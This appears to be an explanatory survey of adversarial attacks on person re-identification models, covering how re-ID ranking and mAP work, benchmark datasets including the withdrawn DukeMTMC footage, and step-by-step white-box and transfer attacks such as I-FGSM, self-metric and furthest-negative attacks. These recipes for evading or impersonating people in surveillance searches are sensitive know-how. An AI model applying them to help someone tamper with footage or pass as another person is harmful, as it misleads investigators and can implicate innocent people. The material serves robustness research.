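# Adversarial attacks on person re-identification models

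## How re-identification works and how attacks on it are scored

Person re-identification, or re-ID, means finding the same person in images from different cameras. Pedestrians in surveillance footage are often too small and blurred for face recognition, so re-ID models usually rely on whole-body appearance, such as clothes, build, hair or a bag. Suggested uses include retail analytics and following a suspect through a city from a single photograph.

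An adversarial attack on a re-ID model is a deliberate change to an image, or to what someone wears, that makes the model match people wrongly. The change can be too faint for a human to notice. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, gave what they believed to be the first systematic account of the problem. They foresaw that criminals could use such attacks to hide in a database, and that people with sensitive identities could use them to escape tracking.

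### From a camera frame to a ranked list

When a woman walks past a station camera, a detector (a separate network that finds people in video frames) draws a box around her and cuts out the crop. An attack on the detector removes her from the system, since there is no crop to match, while an attack on the re-ID model leaves her crop in place but makes the model match it to the wrong people. Re-ID research normally assumes good crops, as *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) does when it describes the task.

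The re-ID network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images of one person lie close together. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, whose embedding has 2,048 numbers. The newer model in *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stores 4,608. When an operator later searches for the woman, the photograph in hand is the query and the stored crops are the gallery. The system measures the distance from the query's embedding to every embedding in the gallery and sorts the gallery, nearest first. This gives only an ordering, so someone must still decide how far down the list to look, or the system must apply a threshold.

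Distance can mean the straight-line distance between two embeddings or the cosine of the angle between them. Many systems first scale every embedding to length one, and then the choice makes no difference to the ranking. For two vectors a and b of length one, with angle θ between them,

d² = ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos θ.

The squared distance between two unit-length embeddings is d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way, 2 when they are perpendicular and 4 when they are opposite. Sorting by smallest distance therefore gives the same list as sorting by largest cosine, and an attack that raises the distance also lowers the cosine.

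### Training losses, and why the classifier goes

The network learns its embedding from labelled images of several hundred people or more. Most training recipes combine two losses, a loss being a number that training drives down. The identity loss treats every person in the training set as a class. A final layer, the classifier, holds one weight vector w_j for each person j and compares the image's embedding z with all of them. If y is the right person, the cross-entropy loss is

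L_ID = −log [ exp(w_y·z) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z) ].

It is small when z scores much higher against the right person's weight vector than against anyone else's.

The triplet loss does without classes and works on distances. It takes an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same person and a negative image n of someone else:

L_tri = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

The margin m is how much closer the positive must be to the anchor than the negative is. Fauzan and colleagues set it to 0.3. If the positive lies at distance 0.5 and the negative at 0.7, the loss is 0.1, and training keeps moving the positive closer and the negative farther away. Once the gap reaches 0.3, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. Most triplets already meet the margin, so the common "batch-hard" version uses only the farthest positive and the nearest negative for each anchor in a batch.

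*Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) gives a geometric argument that helps explain why the identity loss is not enough by itself. Two embeddings of one person can both sit at 45 degrees to that person's weight vector, and so get the same score for that person, but point in different directions around it. The cosine between them is then 0.5 + 0.5 cos φ, where φ is the angle between their components perpendicular to the weight vector. This cosine can range from 0 to 1, so good classification doesn't guarantee small distances between embeddings of the same person. When Zhou and Chen added the triplet loss to the identity loss in a transformer network, mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100%, explained below) rose from 83.1% to 86.8% on the easier Market-1501 dataset and from 47.1% to 61.0% on the harder MSMT17.

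After training, developers discard the classifier and keep only the embedding. The classifier's outputs correspond to people in the training set, which does not include the people an operator searches for.

The classic attack on an image classifier pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. Bai and colleagues point out that this may leave the distances between images largely intact, in which case the ranking survives. Their metric attack instead changes the distances between embeddings directly and ignores class predictions. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that discarding the classifier also hurts the defender, because part of the robustness that a network gains in training resides there.

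### Rank-1, average precision and the level of chance

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on the whole ranking. Each correct image in a query's ranking has a precision, which is the share of images up to and including it that are correct. The average of these precisions is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries.

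Take a query with three correct images in the gallery, which the model puts at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.722. An attack then pushes the same three images to ranks 40, 90 and 200. The shares become 1/40, 2/90 and 3/200, with an average of about 0.02. Two milder outcomes show how the measures can disagree:

| Ranks of the three correct images | Rank-1 | Average precision |
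|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 | hit | 0.722 |
| 2, 3, 6 | miss | 0.556 |
| 1, 90, 200 | hit | 0.346 |
| 40, 90, 200 | miss | 0.021 |

If the top image drops one place, the search counts as a complete failure under rank-1, but average precision falls by less than a quarter. If two of the three images fall far down the ranking and one stays on top, the search still counts as a success under rank-1, but average precision falls by more than half. An operator who looks through the first ten results finds the person in both cases. A large drop in either number is therefore weak evidence that anyone would have escaped, while a drop in both to near zero is much stronger evidence.

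How near to nothing depends on what chance would give. In a shuffled list of N images, R of them correct, the expected average precision is close to

(R − 1)/(N − 1) + H/N, with H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The left-hand term is roughly the share of correct images in the gallery. H/N is a small addition for correct images that land near the top by chance, where each one raises the score a lot. Market-1501 has 15,913 gallery images, and a typical query has about 15 correct ones among them. The two terms come to 0.0009 and 0.0006, so a random ranking scores an mAP of about 0.15% and a rank-1 accuracy of about 0.1%. An attack can push the score below chance. If all 15 correct images were at the bottom of the list, average precision would be about 0.05%.

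A more practical yardstick is the score of a network with no re-ID training. *From Poses to Identity* (2025) reports that one such network, trained on ordinary photographs, reached 3.34% mAP and 11.4% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501. A model that still scores 3% mAP under attack thus ranks people about as well as a network that never learned the task. Some attacks push scores much lower. The strongest attack that Zhou and colleagues ran with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale reduced an undefended ResNet-50 from 78.5% to 0.20% mAP and from 92.0% to 0.17% rank-1 accuracy, which is hardly distinguishable from random ranking.

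These scores suit attacks that try to hide someone. When the attacker wants to pass for another person, a fall in mAP shows only that the correct person ranks lower. The relevant measure is how high the attacker's image ranks in a search for the chosen target.

### The datasets and what current models score on them

Market-1501 dates from 2015 and has become the standard benchmark. It holds 32,668 images of 1,501 people, taken by six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University. The training set covers 751 of these people and the test set covers the other 750, with 3,368 queries. The test gallery also includes 2,798 distractors, which are images that match no query. Scoring ignores gallery images that show the query person from the same camera as the query, so correct matches must come from a different camera. Images of other people from the query's camera stay in the list as possible errors.

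That rule makes it possible to raise a model's score without making it any better at recognising people. Fauzan and colleagues raised the mAP of their ResNet-50 by 2.19 points, from 86.2%, just by lowering the scores of all gallery images from the query's camera. A two-point gap between two papers can come from this kind of adjustment alone, so small differences in the attack literature also deserve caution.

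MSMT17 is larger and harder. It has 126,441 images of 4,101 people, taken by 15 cameras indoors and outdoors, at different times of day and in different weather. Only 1,041 of the people are in the training set, and the other 3,060 are in the test set.

DukeMTMC-reID contains 36,411 images of 1,404 people from eight cameras at Duke University, with 702 people for training and 702 for the test queries. The crops come from DukeMTMC, a larger set of tracking video that researchers shot on campus in 2014 and released in 2016. In 2019 Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace published *Duke MTMC*, an investigation of who was using the footage. Their work and reporting by the Financial Times led the university to withdraw the dataset that May. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) summarises their findings: more than 2,000 students and visitors appeared in the footage,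 and the companies that had tested re-ID research on it or on datasets derived from it included Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. Two Chinese military academies had also used it.

At least 135 papers used DukeMTMC data between its withdrawal and October 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention*. That same year, an ethics review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected to a paper that relied on the data, saying that people had been filmed without consent and that students had little power to refuse. Researchers at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) put much of the blame on derived datasets. DukeMTMC's creators said they had never meant it for face recognition research, but the derived dataset DukeMTMC-reID turned it into a re-ID benchmark. Derived datasets also circulate separately from the original, so copies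 remain available after the original is withdrawn.

Papers from 2026 still report Duke scores, including Zhou and Chen in November and *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) in September. Researchers probably still use Duke so they can compare their results with earlier ones, which requires testing on the same images. Li and colleagues, for example, compare FM-ReID's Duke result with those of models going back to 2018. Attack researchers also test on Duke data, as Bai and colleagues did in 2019, before or around the time of the withdrawal, and Zhou and colleagues did in 2025.

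The best models now score close to the maximum on Market-1501 when images are unaltered. Among models that embed each image separately, FM-ReID (2026) and *DRFormer* (2026) score at or near the top on all three datasets. *DRFormer* fuses two large pre-trained image networks and also takes the camera number as input. Other systems improve search results by adding a step. *ANFI* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each embedding using its neighbours in the gallery. *From Poses to Identity* generates eight pictures of the same person in other poses and mixes their embeddings, and those of close neighbours, into the original embedding. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) uses a language model that can read images to recheck the top five candidates.

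| Model | What a search uses | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC-reID | MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-ReID, Li and colleagues | separate embeddings | 92.3 / 96.1 | 85.0 / 92.2 | 79.8 / 91.3 |
| *DRFormer* | separate embeddings, camera number | 92.9 / 97.0 | 85.5 / 92.5 | 78.7 / 91.3 |
| ANFI, Li and colleagues | gallery neighbours | 95.7 / 96.8 | – | 82.9 / 90.3 |
| *From Poses to Identity* | generated poses, neighbours | 94.9 / 97.3 | – | – |
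| *Thinking Before Matching* | language model rechecks top five | 92.5 / 96.5 | – | 69.3 / 86.8 |

*Each cell gives mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent.*

ANFI reaches 86.5% mAP on MSMT17 when it starts from the embeddings of CLIP-ReID, a 2023 model. The ANFI comparison by Li and colleagues also lists Instruct-ReID, a 2024 model that embeds each image separately, at 93.5% mAP on Market-1501, slightly above FM-ReID and DRFormer. A rank-1 accuracy of 97% on Market-1501 means the first result is wrong for only about 100 of the 3,368 queries. The best rank-1 accuracy was 44.4% when the dataset appeared and 93.8% when Bai and colleagues wrote. Attack studies tend to use networks weaker than the current best, such as the ResNet-50 with 78.5% mAP that Zhou and colleagues tested.

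All these scores come from models trained and tested on images from the same cameras, and they fall steeply when the cameras differ. Balasubramanian took a CLIP-ReID model trained on MSMT17, where it scored 66.2% mAP, and ran it unchanged on eight other datasets. Its scores included 58.3% on Duke, 50.6% on Market-1501, 38.6% on low-resolution footage from an underground station and 7.9% on photographs of celebrities. Even without an attack, a camera operator who installs a ready-made model should expect scores closer to these than to those in the table.

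### What an attacker can choose

An attack aims either for evasion, where a person's images fail to match each other, or for impersonation, where a person's image matches a chosen other person. Much of the literature calls these non-targeted and targeted attacks. In an example from Bai and colleagues, noise too faint to see lowered a query's similarity to a gallery image of the same person from 0.829 to 0.105, and raised its similarity to a gallery image of a stranger from 0.120 to 0.803. Impersonation ought to be harder, because the embedding has to land near the chosen person's, while evasion works if it moves far enough in almost any direction.

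Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's structure and parameters, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the distance. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The attacker usually crafts the change on a surrogate, a model they do have, and relies on transfer, meaning that the change also works on the unseen target. The term "black-box" covers a wide range of difficulty. Bai and colleagues apply it whenever the target differs from the surrogate in structure, parameters or both, so two networks trained on the same Market-1501 images qualify. A commercial system with unknown training data differs much more from any surrogate.

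A digital attack edits pixel values after the camera has taken the picture. Researchers normally limit the edit with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. Bai and colleagues use ε = 5 by default, so no value changes by more than 2% of the full range. The attacker needs access to the image files or to the connection that transmits them. A physical attack needs no such access, only a printed pattern on clothing or a bag. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the wearer will accept, but it covers a small part of the picture and has to keep working as the wearer turns and the light changes. Some studies combine features of both. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) trains a network to produce a patch and pastes it onto the photograph in software, so the patch resembles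 a physical attack but avoids the difficulties of printing it and putting it on fabric.

That patch goes on the query, whereas Bai and colleagues alter the gallery, so the scores of the two designs are not directly comparable. Altering one query shifts every distance in its ranking at once. In the gallery, an evader has to alter each stored image of themselves separately, and a single unaltered one can stay at rank 1, as in the third row of the worked example. Which design is more realistic depends on who is searching and with what image. If the police search with an ordinary photograph of a suspect who wears an adversarial jacket in the street, the altered images are all in the gallery.

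If someone wears a jacket with an adversarial pattern every day, it appears in both the query and the gallery images, and evasion is harder than tests that alter only one of the two suggest. A pattern that moves every image of the wearer to the same unusual region of the embedding space would defeat a search that uses a photograph without the jacket, but it would also make the images with the jacket match each other better than before.

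## Digital attacks with full knowledge of the model

Early studies of attacks on re-ID assumed an attacker with a copy of the network and access to the image files. These are the easiest conditions for an attacker, so the results show the worst case for whoever runs the system. They don't show what an outsider could do without the network's parameters and, usually, without the files. When Bai and colleagues altered Market-1501 images to fool one network, their strongest method brought that network's mAP below 1%. mAP stayed above 20% when they tried the altered images on other networks.

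### Why an attack on the classifier falls short

An attacker with the complete network can reuse earlier attacks on image classifiers. The attacker restores the classifier that developers discard after training, then computes which pixel changes make the predicted class less likely. Bai and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on Market-1501 with the identity loss, and mAP fell only from 77.52% to 52.93%. A metric attack with the same iterative method and a budget of ε = 5 lowered it to 0.367%.

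If two images of one person lie close together in feature space, just inside a class boundary, a classification attack can push both across it. The classifier then mislabels both images, but they remain close together and still match. In the experiment, only the gallery images changed, so each moved away from its clean query, but the attack's objective did not reward a large distance.

*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that lowering the predicted person's score also pushes the embedding in a poor direction. The attack pushes it directly against that person's weight vector, but the predicted person is just the one in the training set whom the query most resembles. Moving away from that person is only loosely related to moving away from the query's true matches.

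Zheng and colleagues compared three classification attacks with the opposite-direction attack, which works on the embedding and is explained below. They altered the queries of Market-1501 but not the gallery. Their ResNet-50 scored 70.28% mAP on unaltered queries.

| ε | Most damaging of three classification attacks | Opposite-direction attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.76 | 63.93 |
| 4 | 43.02 | 38.24 |
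| 8 | 17.93 | 7.84 |
| 12 | 6.83 | 2.03 |
| 16 | 3.09 | 0.72 |

*mAP in per cent; lower means a stronger attack.*

At ε = 2 the attack on the embedding has no advantage. At ε = 16 even the classification attacks ruin the ranking, because the class scores are a linear function of the embedding and cannot change much unless the embedding does. Classification attacks therefore harm retrieval as a side effect, but they need a larger ε to do the same harm. On ordinary classification, they can be stronger than the attack on the embedding. With ε = 2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the opposite-direction attack left 57.0% of top predictions correct, while an iterated classification attack left 15.5%.

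### The metric attack, step by step

Write F(x) for the embedding of image x. Let p be the query and x a gallery image of the same person. The metric attack of Bai and colleagues discards the training loss and replaces it with the squared distance that the search itself uses:

D(x) = ‖F(p) − F(x)‖².

The network's parameters stay fixed, and only the pixels of x change. The attacker looks for a change r, with no entry larger than ε in size, that makes D(x + r) as large as possible. The gradient g has one entry for each pixel value, and g_i is the rate at which D rises when value i rises. For small changes,

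D(x + r) ≈ D(x) + g_1·r_1 + g_2·r_2 + g_3·r_3 + …

Each term is largest when r_i has the same sign as g_i and uses the whole budget. This gives the one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

Every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε, however small its gradient. The predicted gain in D is ε times the sum of all the |g_i|, which has many terms.

Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the embedding. A common input size for re-ID networks is 256 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 98,304 values. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any one of them by 1 moves the embedding 0.000002 towards or away from the query. Changing a single value by 5 then moves the embedding by 0.00001, which is too little to affect a search. If all 98,304 values change by 5, each in whichever direction moves the embedding away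 from the query, the embedding moves by about 0.98. This is a large distance for embeddings of length one, which are 1.41 apart when perpendicular and 2 apart when opposite.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because most of the small movements cancel when each value goes up or down by 5 at random. The typical total is the square root of 98,304 times 0.00001, or about 0.003. A network can therefore tolerate grainy footage and still fail under an adversarial change that is no larger at any pixel.

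Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide after a full-sized step. The iterated version (I-FGSM) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_0 = x,
x_(n+1) = clip( x_n + α · sign(g_n) ),

where g_n is the gradient of D at x_n and α is the step size. The clip function returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range. Bai and colleagues use α = 1 and about six steps when ε = 5. A pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 95 and 105. If its gradient stays positive, it reaches 105 after five steps and the clip holds it there on the sixth. If the sign flips halfway through, it ends up back near 100.

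A third version, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It steps in the direction of a running total of gradients:

m_(n+1) = μ · m_n + g_n / ‖g_n‖₁,
x_(n+1) = clip( x_n + α · sign(m_(n+1)) ).

Dividing g_n by the sum of its absolute entries puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. Bai and colleagues set μ = 1, so the oldest gradient counts as much as the newest. A pixel whose gradient was clearly positive for four steps keeps rising even if the gradient turns slightly negative on the fifth. The steadier path slightly weakens the attack on the known network but helps it work on networks the attacker has not seen.

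They ran all three versions with ε = 5 against four networks:

| Network and training loss | Unaltered | One step | Iterated | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, identity | 77.52 | 7.05 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| ResNeXt-50, identity | 78.21 | 10.47 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-121, identity | 79.08 | 9.18 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-50, triplet | 67.86 | 4.32 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

*mAP in per cent on Market-1501, with altered gallery images.*

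A single step causes most of the drop in the score, and the iterated attack brings it close to the 0.15% of a random ranking. On DukeMTMC-reID, scores under the iterated attack were between 0.07% and 0.19%. The network trained with the triplet loss scored lowest under every version of the attack, even though this loss trains distances directly and might be expected to protect them.

For the ResNet-50 with the identity loss, the mean distance from a query to its correct gallery images rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these are plain distances between unit-length embeddings, the embeddings of the altered images ended up roughly at right angles to the query's, with a cosine similarity near zero. If they are squared distances, as in the formula for D, the mean cosine similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.29.

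Impersonation needs only a change of sign. The reference p is now a photograph of the person the attacker wants to match, and the attack makes the distance smaller:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(g).

The iterated and momentum versions change in the same way. Bai and colleagues illustrate the result with ranked lists. In one, a search for a woman returned altered images of men near the top. All the mAP figures in the table concern evasion, so they don't measure how often impersonation succeeds.

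### Attacks that need fewer reference images

A metric attack needs a second image to measure distance from, which for evasion is another photograph of the same person. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, call such images guides. A pushing guide shows the person the attacked image should move away from, and a pulling guide shows someone it should move towards. Bouniot and colleagues studied how well an attacker could do without a guide, and how much better with several.

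Their self-metric attack uses the attacked image as its own pushing guide. It makes the altered image x′ as distant as possible from the clean original:

S(x′) = ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖².

The attack cannot start from the clean image, x′ = x, because S is at its minimum there. The gradient of S is 2Jᵀ(F(x′) − F(x)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. At x′ = x, the difference F(x′) − F(x) is zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the sign update changes nothing.

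The attack therefore first adds a small random change η to the copy, which makes the next gradient approximately 2JᵀJη. Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the parts of η to which the network is most sensitive, so even a random start soon leads to a harmful direction.

An attack that pushes an image's embedding away from its original position also pushes it away from the embeddings of the person's other images, because training placed them close together. If a gallery image of the same person lies at distance 0.5 from the clean query, and the attack moves the query by 1.3, then by the triangle inequality the distance between the two images becomes at least 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8.

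Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, avoid the zero gradient at the start in another way. At each step they copy the clean image, turn a randomly placed rectangle of the copy grey, and push the attacked image away from that copy. The gradient is not zero because the copy differs from the original. They chose grey because they had noticed that existing metric attacks mostly disturb colour, so a search returns people with the wrong colour of top, trousers or backpack. In a test with ε = 5, their attack reduced mAP from 72.1% to 9.6%, compared with 11.1% for the self-metric attack.

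The opposite-direction attack of Zheng and colleagues is older and also needs no second photograph. It tries to turn the embedding around. If u is the clean query's embedding scaled to length one and u′ the altered query's, the attack minimises

‖u′ + u‖².

This reaches zero when u′ = −u. A gallery image with a cosine of 0.8 to the clean query would then have a cosine of −0.8 to the altered one.

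For unit-length embeddings, ‖u′ + u‖² = 2 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between u′ and u, and the self-metric objective is ‖u′ − u‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. The two add up to 4, so minimising the first is the same as maximising the second. Yet Bouniot and colleagues found their attack far stronger, which suggests that the starting point matters. The gradient formula that Zheng and colleagues give treats the embedding's length as constant, and at the first step it points from u straight towards −u. A move exactly along that line shortens the embedding without turning it, so the cosine stays the same. The attack works because real pixel changes also push the embedding sideways, and later steps can then turn it. The need for these later steps may explain why the attack had no advantage at ε = 2, where the schedule allows only about two steps.

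The attack also cannot completely reverse the embeddings of the network it was tested on. That network uses the pooled output of a ResNet-50, and in the standard design none of those 2,048 numbers can be negative, so the angle between two embeddings cannot exceed 90 degrees. A right angle is still enough to make a search fail, and the results at ε = 16 are close to what one would expect from it. *U-Turn*, the later journal version, tests the attack on five retrieval datasets and reports a higher success rate than classification attacks throughout.

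The furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues goes the other way and uses as many images as the attacker can find. It maximises

(sum of distances to images of the same person) − (sum of distances to images of the furthest other person).

The second sum matters because a search ranks images by their distance from the query. Suppose pushing alone raises the distance to the correct images from 0.5 to 1.2, but every stranger's images are at least 1.3 from the altered query, so the correct images still rank first. If the attack also pulls the query towards a stranger, that stranger's images might be only 0.6 away and rank ahead of the correct ones. Pulling alone can also fail, because the query can move closer to a stranger and still remain near the correct images.

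Pulling the query towards the furthest identity also moves it away from the correct images. The nearest other identity would be easier to reach, but the query would stay near its starting point. Bouniot and colleagues found that pulling towards the furthest identity was consistently better than pulling towards a random one. Pushing away from the correct images mattered more at small budgets, pulling mattered more at large ones, and combining them worked better than either alone at every budget. They advise using the self-metric attack when only one image is available and the furthest-negative attack when two or more are.

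### Altering the query or the gallery

In the gallery attack of Bai and colleagues, the reference p is the query photograph itself. The attacker must know this photograph in advance and be able to overwrite stored crops. An employee with database access might be able to overwrite the crops, but would rarely know which photograph an investigator will search with months later. A more realistic attacker would use another photograph of the person, and the resulting change would fit the real query less exactly.

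Zheng and colleagues chose to alter the query because a database can hold millions of images, and their attack uses no information about those images. The attacker has to control the photograph that the operator searches with, for example by supplying it or by tampering with it on the way to the system. An altered query affects only the searches that use it, and an operator who doubts the result can try another photograph.

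A gallery image seems easier to attack than a query if the attacker knows which query it will be compared with. Gong and colleagues used the iterated metric attack on queries, with ε = 5 and 15 steps, and reduced mAP from 72.1% to 4.3%. Bai and colleagues attacked gallery images with the same ε and fewer than half as many steps, and reduced mAP to 0.367%. Each of their altered gallery images only had to move away from one known embedding, while an altered query has to move away from all the correct gallery images, none of which the attack used as a reference. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks may account for part of the gap.

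More recent tests mostly alter the query. The fall from 78.49% to 0.20% mAP described earlier is among the results Zhou and colleagues reported in November 2025. They take the guides for the furthest-negative attack from the other queries, so the attacker needs access to the model but not to the gallery. Their figures for the undefended ResNet-50 come from a 2024 study of defences by Wei and colleagues.

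| Attack on the query | Other images needed | ε = 5, 15 steps (Gong and colleagues) | ε = 8, 16 steps (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.1 | 78.49 |
| Iterated metric attack | same person | 4.3 | 1.25 |
| Self-metric | none | 11.1 | 0.27 |
| Grey rectangle | none | 9.6 | – |
| Furthest-negative | same person and others | – | 0.20 |

*mAP in per cent on Market-1501.*

The iterated metric attack, which uses a second photograph of the person, does more damage than the self-metric attack at ε = 5 but less at ε = 8. The self-metric attack may gain more from a larger ε because it starts in a random direction and needs some steps to find a good one, but the networks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison. The difference matters little to someone searching the gallery at ε = 8, where even the weakest attack leaves a rank-1 accuracy of 1.95%. Raising ε to 10 lowers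 the three mAP scores only slightly further, to between 0.18% and 1.09%, because they are already near zero.

### Searching with a different distance

The attacker also needs to know how the system compares embeddings. Before deep networks took over, many re-ID systems learned their distance from data. The usual form is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(p, x) = (F(p) − F(x))ᵀ M (F(p) − F(x)),

where M is a matrix that gives some directions in the embedding space more weight than others. With M equal to the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. Bai and colleagues tested a well-known method of learning M called XQDA (cross-view quadratic discriminant analysis). On unaltered images it brought no benefit. Their ResNet-50 scored 75.86% mAP with XQDA and 77.52% with Euclidean distance.

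Adversarial images did less damage when the search used a different distance from the one they were optimised against. This was true of images optimised against Euclidean distance when the search used XQDA, and of the reverse.

For example, suppose the embedding has two dimensions, and M weights the first by 4 and the second by 0.25. An attack on Euclidean distance might move the embedding by 1 along the second dimension, for a squared distance of 1, but the search would compute only 0.25 using M. An attacker who knew M would move the embedding by the same amount along the first dimension instead, for a squared distance of 4.

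The protection is limited, however, because mAP still fell quickly for every combination of distances as the budget grew. It also depends on keeping M secret. An attacker who has the whole system also has M and can put it directly into the loss, since the metric attack works with any distance that has a gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore treat a change of distance as a mild kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network but not the distance used in the final comparison.

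### Larger and newer networks

Most of these results come from ResNet-50, a roughly ten-year-old design. A larger network of the same family does no better. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 that scored 86.06% mAP on unaltered Market-1501 queries, and the furthest-negative attack at ε = 8 reduced it to 0.23%. APNet, a 2021 network that learns which parts of the image to attend to, fell from 78.52% to 0.72%. Dataset size made little difference either. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on MSMT17 fell from 48.10% to 0.13%, and one on the smaller CUHK03 dataset fell from 42.98% to 0.10%. These tests do not include the models that now lead on unaltered images, such as FM-ReID and DRFormer.

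A 2018 model that divides the image into horizontal strips and embeds each strip separately seemed more robust. Even at ε = 16, the opposite-direction attack by Zheng and colleagues left it with 21.52% mAP, compared with 0.72% for the plain ResNet-50. The strips may make it harder to move the whole embedding at once. But uninformative gradients can also cause a white-box attack to miss harmful changes that exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

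*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) gives three checks for this problem: accuracy under attack must not rise as the budget grows, it must fall to about zero at a very large budget, and it must stay the same when the attack gets five times as many steps or three fresh starts. The strip-based network meets the first condition, with mAP falling from 28.42% at ε = 12 to 21.52% at ε = 16. The published results stop at ε = 16 and use a single step schedule, so the other two conditions are untested. Without results from a stronger attack, 21.52% is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case mAP at that budget.

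The place-recognition study also suggests that older re-ID tests understate the danger of very small changes. Place recognition uses the same kind of search, but on photographs of places instead of people. The study attacked two 2024 networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, using 20 steps and a budget of ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale. The share of searches with a correct top result fell to 0.0% on all four test sets for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ. The opposite-direction attack of 2018 barely affected the ranking of people at ε = 2, but it took only about two steps at that budget. Although the images and networks differ between the two studies, a modern attack with more steps would probably do far more damage to a re-ID network at ε = 1 or 2 than the published figures show.

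## Digital attacks on models the attacker has not seen

Few attackers have a copy of the re-ID model that a camera network runs. The rest have to craft the pixel changes on a surrogate, such as a public model, and rely on them to transfer to the target. Some of the damage usually carries over, because models trained for the same task come to depend on similar visual cues, such as the colour of a top or the outline of a bag, and a change that disrupts one of these cues in the surrogate can also disrupt it in the target. Changes that exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate do not transfer.

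### Three gaps and a measure of damage

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of transfer that an attack may have to achieve. In cross-model transfer, the target has a different architecture from the surrogate, for example a transformer instead of a ResNet-50. In cross-dataset transfer, the target was trained on a different dataset, so it arranges people differently in its embedding space, and the attacker usually has to alter unfamiliar pictures as well. In cross-test transfer, the operator's pictures come from a different source than the target's training images, as when a shop installs a ready-made model.

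Models are less accurate on a dataset they weren't trained on, even without an attack, so an attack has less accuracy to remove. Bian and colleagues tested eight models trained on Market-1501, which averaged 76.7% mAP on unaltered Market queries but 21.6% on unaltered Duke queries.

Transfer studies run one attack against many targets and so need a single figure for the damage. Bian and colleagues use the mean drop rate, which they take from Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*:

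mean drop rate = (A − A_adv) / A.

The mean drop rate is (A − A_adv)/A, where A is the average mAP of all the target models on unaltered queries and A_adv is their average mAP under attack. If an attack lowers the average from 76.7% to 21.2%, the mean drop rate is (76.7 − 21.2)/76.7, or 72.4%.

The formula averages the scores before it divides, so models that were more accurate before the attack count for more. Suppose one target falls from 80% to 40% and another from 20% to 2%. Their separate drops of 50% and 90% average 70%, but the mean drop rate is (50 − 21)/50, or 58%. A high drop rate can also leave a usable system. The 21.2% that remains in the example above is far more than the 3.34% that a network with no re-ID training scored on Market-1501.

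### Crafting on one model or on several

Bai and colleagues altered gallery images to attack each of their four networks, reducing that network's mAP to about 1% or less, and then tested the same images on the other three. All four networks were pretrained on the same ordinary photographs and then trained on the same Market-1501 images, so they differed only in architecture or training loss. The table shows how the ResNet-50 trained with the identity loss performed under the momentum attack with ε = 5.

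| Surrogate | mAP of the ResNet-50 (identity loss) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 77.52 |
| The same network | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121, identity loss | 22.29 |
| ResNeXt-50, identity loss | 23.01 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 32.31 |
| The last three together | 14.94 |

The least useful surrogate had the same architecture and training images as the target and differed only in its training loss. An attacker who guesses the right architecture may therefore gain less than expected, although this surrogate was also the least accurate of the four networks.

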